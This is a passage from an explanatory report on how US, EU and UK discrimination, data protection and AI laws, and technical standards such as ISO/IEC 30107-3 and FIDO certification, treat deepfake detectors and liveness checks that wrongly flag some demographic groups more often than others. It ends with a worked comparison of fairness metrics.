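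### Disparate impact in hiring

Discrimination law can give a wrongly flagged person their own claim. The more natural claim is disparate impact, where a neutral practice burdens one group more than others without enough justification, whatever the company intended. Disparate treatment, where an employer or lender treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, is a poorer fit because a detector doesn't usually take race as an input, and the company using it may not know that it makes more errors on some groups.

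The Supreme Court recognised such claims in employment in 1971, and Congress added the test to the main employment discrimination statute, Title VII, in 1991. The test has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
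3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

The first step is difficult because the four-fifths rule misses even large gaps in false alarms, so the applicant would probably have to rely on a statistical test, which needs a lot of data. At the second step, an employer could point to the North Korean cases to show that it has good reason to check identities, but it would still have to show that this detector catches enough fakes to be worth using.

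The applicant's case may be strongest at the third step. A ten-minute second check for everyone flagged would prevent many wrongful rejections at modest cost. For liveness checks, the applicant could also point to a rival product that catches as many attacks with a smaller gap between groups, as some did in NIST's 2023 test.

Separate federal laws cover age and disability. Two appeals courts have held that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. This gap is serious because active liveness checks often fail older people. Disabled applicants, however, can ask for a reasonable accommodation without proving that other disabled people fail more often.

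### The federal retreat and the dispute over lending

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later closed pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so job applicants can still sue, but they have lost the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit.

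The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in credit. Its main regulation, Regulation B, had long referred to a practice's effects as well as its intent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the reference to effects in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*.

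The legal dispute is over the words "on the basis of". According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB reads them as referring to the reason for a decision, not its effects. The agency adds that the act never mentions disparate impact and that the original regulation relied on legislative history. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same words in its 1971 employment decision, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). They sued in Washington in May. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two other groups filed a second case in Massachusetts in October.

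The mortgage industry argues that disparate-impact rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Supporters answer that without such rules, lenders can keep using a practice that needlessly excludes people as long as the exclusion is unintentional.

The industry's argument is weaker for detectors than for lending standards. Every false alarm is a real person wrongly flagged as fake, so a bank can reduce these errors for one group without accepting anyone it meant to keep out. It can improve its software or add a second check for everyone. The argument does apply to separate thresholds by race, which would treat people differently because of their race. The federal identity guidelines rule out such thresholds for face matching.

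It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the credit law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. If a court strikes down the rule, that might not help people refused credit in the meantime, because the law protects lenders that followed an official regulation in good faith.

### Colorado, Illinois and California

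Colorado passed the broadest of the state laws in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law focuses instead on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it.

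Whether these laws cover a tool that only tests authenticity depends on their definitions:

| State | Status | Tools covered | A tool that only tests authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | From January 2027 | Those whose outputs materially influence decisions on jobs, lending and other important matters | Probably, if a flag leads to a refusal |
| Illinois | Since January 2026 | AI used in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions | Very probably, in hiring |
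| California | Since October 2025 | Computational processes that make or assist decisions about employment | Very probably, in hiring |

Colorado's law covers software that processes personal data and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations and classifications, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). A detector's "fake" label is a classification. If a flag ends the application, a company would have only a weak argument that the detector judges a recording and not a person's suitability. An exemption could matter more, because the 2024 law exempted many anti-fraud tools unless they used facial recognition, and a similar exemption in the new law could leave out a detector that only examines a voice.

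Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers must also tell people that they are using AI. The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer outputs, such as predictions or decisions, from their input, so it includes deepfake detectors.

California's employment regulations exclude tools such as firewalls, anti-virus programs and spam filters, but only if the tool does not make a decision about employment. A vendor therefore could not rely on the exclusion for a detector that automatically rejects applicants, even if it compared the detector to a spam filter. The regulations also require employers to keep data from such systems for four years, and make the quality of any anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or defence.

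Federal pressure could weaken these laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that a Trump administration executive order challenges state AI laws, though an order alone cannot repeal them.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company in Chicago rejects a 58-year-old Black woman because a deepfake detector flagged her video interview. She could bring a disparate impact claim for race or sex under Title VII after filing a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. She would need to use state law for a disparate impact claim based on age, because the federal appeals court covering Illinois is one of two that don't let job applicants bring such claims under the federal age discrimination law. She might also be able to sue the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a claim against a hiring-software company proceed in 2024 on the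 theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

One job applicant's false alarm would prove almost nothing about the detector. If the detector's actual false alarm rates were 2% for one group and 6% for hers, she would need data on about 375 genuine applicants from each group to have a good chance of showing that the gap was not due to luck. The vendor probably has the scores. The employer knows whom it rejected and may have asked applicants their race and sex. Unless someone has already combined the two sets of records, she can get them only through a lawsuit. She must first learn that a detector flagged her.

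Even the combined records might not show whether the detector wrongly flagged one group more often. If the employer rejected everyone flagged without a second check, nobody would know which of them were real. If 1% of applicants in each group were fake, as in the earlier hiring example, the detector would flag 2.9% of one group and 6.9% of the other, and the employer could claim that the second group contained more fraudsters. Her experts would have to run the detector on recordings of people whose identity they had confirmed.

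Even if the applicant won, she might recover little. Title VII does not allow compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact, only remedies such as back pay or an order to change the practice. The employer could also avoid back pay by showing that it would have hired someone else anyway. A group of applicants who had all failed the same detector would have a more practical case.

### A refused bank customer

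If a bank's liveness check flags a Black man three times and the bank refuses to serve him, his rights depend first on what he asked for. If he applied for a credit card, the bank must give him the main reasons for the refusal or tell him how to get them, though it might say only that it could not verify his identity. He could sue under the credit law, but he would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading and overcome the bank's good-faith defence. If he wanted only a current account with no credit, the credit law would not apply, but a separate federal law against race discrimination in contracts would. That law requires proof of intent.

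He would have a better claim if he had failed the check because of a disability, such as facial paralysis. Federal disability law requires banks to make reasonable changes to their procedures. He would have to show that he needed another way to prove his identity and that the bank refused one, but he would not have to show error rates for other people. The bank could defend itself by showing that the change would fundamentally alter its service. If he won under the federal law, he could usually get a court order for access but not damages.

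Error rates by race would be even harder to obtain than in the hiring case. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, so the bank probably does not know the race of the people it refused. Experts for either side could estimate race from surnames and addresses, or test the liveness check on volunteers. The bank already knows most applicants' dates of birth, so it could calculate refusal rates by age.

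## How European and British rules and technical standards treat unequal detector errors

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates software according to its purpose. From December 2027, it will probably impose strict duties on an employer that uses a deepfake detector on job applicants, but probably not on a bank whose liveness check wrongly turns away the same people. Data protection and discrimination law cover both tools in the EU and Britain, but none of these laws sets a maximum gap between groups' error rates.

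### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of the relevant uses are listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets that list. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

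The biometric entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers software that identifies people without their active involvement, sorts them by sensitive characteristics or infers their emotions. It leaves out biometric verification, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. The Commission's example is logging in to a bank account. A liveness check does not even confirm a person's identity.

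The entry on credit covers software that assesses creditworthiness, but not software used to detect financial fraud. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes this exception as covering systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud from patterns and anomalies. A liveness check that protects a bank account or a loan application is therefore probably outside the list.

The AI Act excludes verification because, according to its preamble, verification probably affects people's rights much less than remote identification does. That is a reasonable argument about surveillance, because a customer who takes a selfie knows about the check. But it is a poor reason to leave out the risk of wrongful refusal, which can block someone's access to a bank account.

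A bank could lose these exclusions by combining tools. The Commission treats several AI components as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. If a selfie flagged as suspicious by a liveness check lowered an applicant's credit score, the check would probably become part of a high-risk system.

The employment entry covers software for recruiting or selecting people, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The vendor of a deepfake detector could argue that its product judges a video, not a candidate. The best support for this argument is the Commission's example of software that checks a professional licence against an official register, which is exempt as a "narrow procedural task". But a detector makes an estimate that is sometimes wrong, while the licence check only looks up whether the register lists the licence.

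The Commission also interprets the exemptions narrowly, and software that scores the data it receives is unlikely to qualify for this exemption. A detector more closely resembles the Commission's example of background-check software whose alerts influence which applicants advance, which is high-risk. That software also profiles applicants, which rules out any exemption, whereas a detector that examines only the recording might not profile them. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a tool off the high-risk list.

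The exclusion for verification applies only to the biometric entry in the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A platform that uses selfie checks to remove couriers, as Manjang alleged happened in Britain, may therefore still fall under the employment entry, which covers software used to end a working relationship. The Commission counts permanently suspending a platform account as ending that relationship.

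Annex III's entry on public benefits has no exception for fraud detection. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler then investigates, because a flag can delay or suspend payment. A deepfake detector that screens benefit claims would be hard to distinguish from this example.

A liveness check on the login page of a government website is more likely to be outside the list, since the Commission treats face authentication for an online police reporting service as verification. The answer is less clear for a check built into a benefit claim, because the check does not assess whether the person is entitled to the money, but failing it may stop the claim.

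| Use | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness check at a bank | Probably not | Using its score in a credit decision |
| Deepfake detector in a job interview | Probably | Flags that cannot affect an applicant's chances |
| Deepfake detector for benefit claims | Very probably | Using it only for a service that is not an essential benefit |
| Liveness check for logging in to a public service | Probably not | Building it into a benefit claim |

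Vendors decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the product in an EU database, and regulators can overrule them.

### Duties for high-risk tools and when they start

The developer of a high-risk system must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people its customers will use it on, and must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A vendor that relied on FaceForensics++, where less than 5% of the real videos show African or Indian people, would struggle to meet this duty in much of Europe. The developer must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, with results for specific groups where appropriate. The Act does not define "appropriate", so a vendor could report a large gap and argue that it is acceptable.

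Under the human oversight duty, the system's design must let staff understand its limits and override its output. The employer or agency using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. A reviewer who sees only the same dark video as the software may repeat its mistake, so effective oversight would usually require a second check that does not rely on that video.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

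A vendor that sells the first unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use high-risk systems, and their suppliers, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

This could matter a great deal for deepfake detectors, because vendors have to update them as new generators appear. If regulators treat retraining as a significant change, most detectors will soon come under the duties, but vendors will have a reason to delay updates, including those that would narrow gaps in error rates between groups. If retraining doesn't count, a detector first sold in November 2027 could stay exempt for years.

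### Sensitive data for finding bias

A company cannot compare error rates by race or disability without knowing who belongs to each group. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on race and health, though not on age or sex. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use this restricted data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems, so a bank can rely on it even if its liveness check is not high-risk.

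Under the European Union's conditions, a company may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find it. The company must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. National Law Review reported that EU data protection authorities had recommended in January that such use remain strictly necessary and subject to strong safeguards.

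A company testing for false alarms has a good argument that synthetic faces are not enough, because they cannot show how often a detector flags real people. The ban on sharing racial data is a bigger obstacle. In the US hiring example, the vendor had the detector's scores and the employer may have known the applicants' race. An EU employer could not simply send the racial data to the vendor, but the vendor could send the scores to the employer, subject to ordinary data protection rules.

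The amendments permit this analysis for tools that are not high-risk but do not require it, so a bank can still choose not to measure its error rates by race.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a tool is high-risk. It gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. Face matching clearly qualifies, but a liveness check or deepfake detector on its own probably doesn't. The Commission points out that the AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that it be used for unique identification.

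Most banks run liveness and face matching on the same selfie, so they need a legal basis for using biometric data. If a bank relies on explicit consent, the customer must be free to refuse, so the bank generally has to offer another way to prove identity. This rule protects privacy, but it also helps customers who cannot pass a liveness check because they cannot blink.

The European Accessibility Act addresses the blinking problem more directly. Since June 2025, it has required banks to make the identification methods in their consumer services accessible to disabled people. This requirement applies whether or not the AI Act treats a liveness check as high-risk.

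Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. The restriction would still apply if an employee approved every flag without examining it.

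The rule can also apply to vendors. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose "fake" label nearly always leads to rejection could be making automated decisions about applicants.

Companies must tell people about these decisions and give meaningful information about the logic behind them. An applicant in Paris is therefore more likely than one in Chicago to learn that a detector flagged her. The right to human review helps her correct her own result but does not entitle her to the detector's error rates for other people.

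Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. A British bank may therefore have more freedom to automate a refusal based only on a liveness check than one based on face matching.

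### Indirect discrimination in Britain

EU law forbids indirect race discrimination in both jobs and services, but its general rules against age and disability discrimination cover only employment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers all these characteristics, as well as sex, in employment and in services. Indirect discrimination occurs in four steps:

1. A company applies the same practice to everyone, such as requiring applicants to pass a liveness check.
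2. The practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
3. It puts the person bringing the claim at that disadvantage.
4. The company cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so most disputes would be about proportionality. A court would consider whether the company could have achieved the same security with less harm, much as a US court does at the third step of the disparate impact test.

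A claimant does not have to explain why the software makes more errors on some groups. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older candidates and candidates from ethnic minorities had failed a civil service test more often than others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they had to prove the disadvantage but not its cause. This helps claimants who challenge detectors, since even researchers have trouble separating the effects of training data, lighting and skin texture. The claimant still needs evidence of unequal results, which was the hardest part of the US cases too.

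The Act's ban on age discrimination in services exempts almost anything a company does in connection with a financial service. An older customer who repeatedly fails a bank's active liveness check therefore probably has no age claim against the bank.

Disabled customers have stronger rights. Service providers must make reasonable adjustments and plan for disabled people in general before any particular customer asks. A bank whose liveness check requires blinking, with no alternative, would struggle to argue that it did not foresee that some customers would be unable to do this.

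Public bodies also have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons, but this did not excuse the police. A benefits office that bought a deepfake detector could not rely on the vendor's assurance alone that the detector was fair, but it could test the product on its own volunteers.

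In its 2024 guidance on biometric recognition, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to assess the risk of discrimination. In the same year, it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance, partly because staff had no clear alternative. In its 2022 guidance, the Equality and Human Rights Commission advises public bodies to consider equality before they adopt AI and to keep monitoring its effects. Neither regulator's guidance gives a figure for an acceptable gap in error rates between groups.

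### What the technical standards require

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines the false alarm and miss rates and how to report them. Laboratories must calculate the miss rate separately for each type of attack, so that good results on printed photos cannot offset bad results on masks. The standard sets no pass mark, and the "levels" that vendors advertise come from testing laboratories' own programmes. Because the standard does not require a breakdown of false alarms by race, sex or age, a claim of compliance is no evidence that a product treats groups equally.

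ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, deals directly with differences between groups. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), it calls for calculating the differences and ratios between groups' error rates but does not prescribe a single fairness score. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) says the standard recommends one threshold for all groups. Some older research sets a separate threshold for each group to maximise its accuracy, which makes a system look fairer than it would be in use.

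Both papers describe ISO/IEC 19795-10 in terms of face-matching errors. A laboratory could apply the same calculations to false alarms in liveness checks, but a buyer should not assume that it has. Like the liveness standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10 helps people measure a gap but sets no limit on how large it can be.

The European specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, covers injection attacks. It separates the method of injection, such as a virtual camera, from the injected material, such as a deepfake. It focuses on whether a product stops attacks and does not appear to require false alarm rates by demographic group.

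Unlike these documents, FIDO certification has pass marks. The FIDO Alliance's programme for remote face verification, launched in 2024, covers both matching and liveness and considers performance by age, sex and skin tone. Buyers still need the number of people tested and the error rates in each group, because a product can be certified despite a problem in a small group, as the earlier example of facial differences shows.

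Sample sizes chosen for one kind of error can be far too small for another. FIDO's original biometric programme, from 2018, required about 245 test subjects. Comparing each with every other gives 29,890 pairs, enough to show a false match rate below roughly 1 in 10,000 if no errors occur. But laboratories measure wrongful rejections per person, so the sample for that error is only 245. If a laboratory divided those people into six equal groups and saw no wrongful rejections in one of them, that group's true rate could still be as high as 7%.

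### Fairness measures that disagree

Even with enough people in each group, a certifier has to choose how to compare the results. Fime, which tests payment and identity products, compared 19 fairness measures under varied real-world conditions in *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*. It found that different measures can lead to different conclusions and that the right choice depends on the type of bias. In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) reported in October that this research, carried out with academic partners, shows why no single measure can reliably assess bias. A separate paper, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index, which scores how inconsistent the measures are on the same system.

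All this work concerns face recognition, but the problem is mathematical and applies to false alarms too. One measure used with ISO/IEC 19795-10 is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For $n$ groups with error rates $e_1,\dots,e_n$ and an average rate $\bar e$, a common version is

$$G=\frac{1}{2\bar e}\cdot\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|e_i-e_j|$$

This is the average difference between two groups, divided by twice the average rate. It is zero when all groups have the same rate. Here are three invented liveness products, each tested on four groups of equal size:

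| | Product X | Product Y | Product Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rates in the four groups | 1%, 1%, 1%, 3% | 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% | 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.4% |
| Largest difference | 2 points | 6 points | 0.3 points |
| Worst group ÷ best group | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Worst group ÷ average | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Product Y looks fairest by the Gini coefficient and by the ratio of worst to best, but every group has far more false alarms with Y than with either of the other products. Z has the largest ratio of worst to best, but it also has the smallest difference, and only Z would meet a 25% limit like the one in the US federal guidelines. A vendor that could choose its measure after seeing the results could present either Y or Z as the fairest product.

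A certifier should therefore fix the measure before testing, publish the error rates for each group, and set a maximum false alarm rate for every group. The maximum would stop a product like Y from passing just because its false alarm rates are similarly high for everyone. A 5% cap, for example, would reject Y and accept X and Z. The certifier could then set a separate limit on the gap between groups to address X's unequal treatment of them.

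A strict limit on the gap requires a much larger test than a cap does. Suppose a product has a 3% false alarm rate overall and in every group, and the certifier wants to be 95% confident that no group's rate exceeds 3.75%, or 25% above the average. For an 80% chance of showing this for any one group, the laboratory would need to test about 3,200 of its members. For a 5% cap, it would need about 450. The DHS trials had around 650 volunteers, so a certifier running a test of that size could enforce a cap for one or two large groups but not a 25% limit on the gap.
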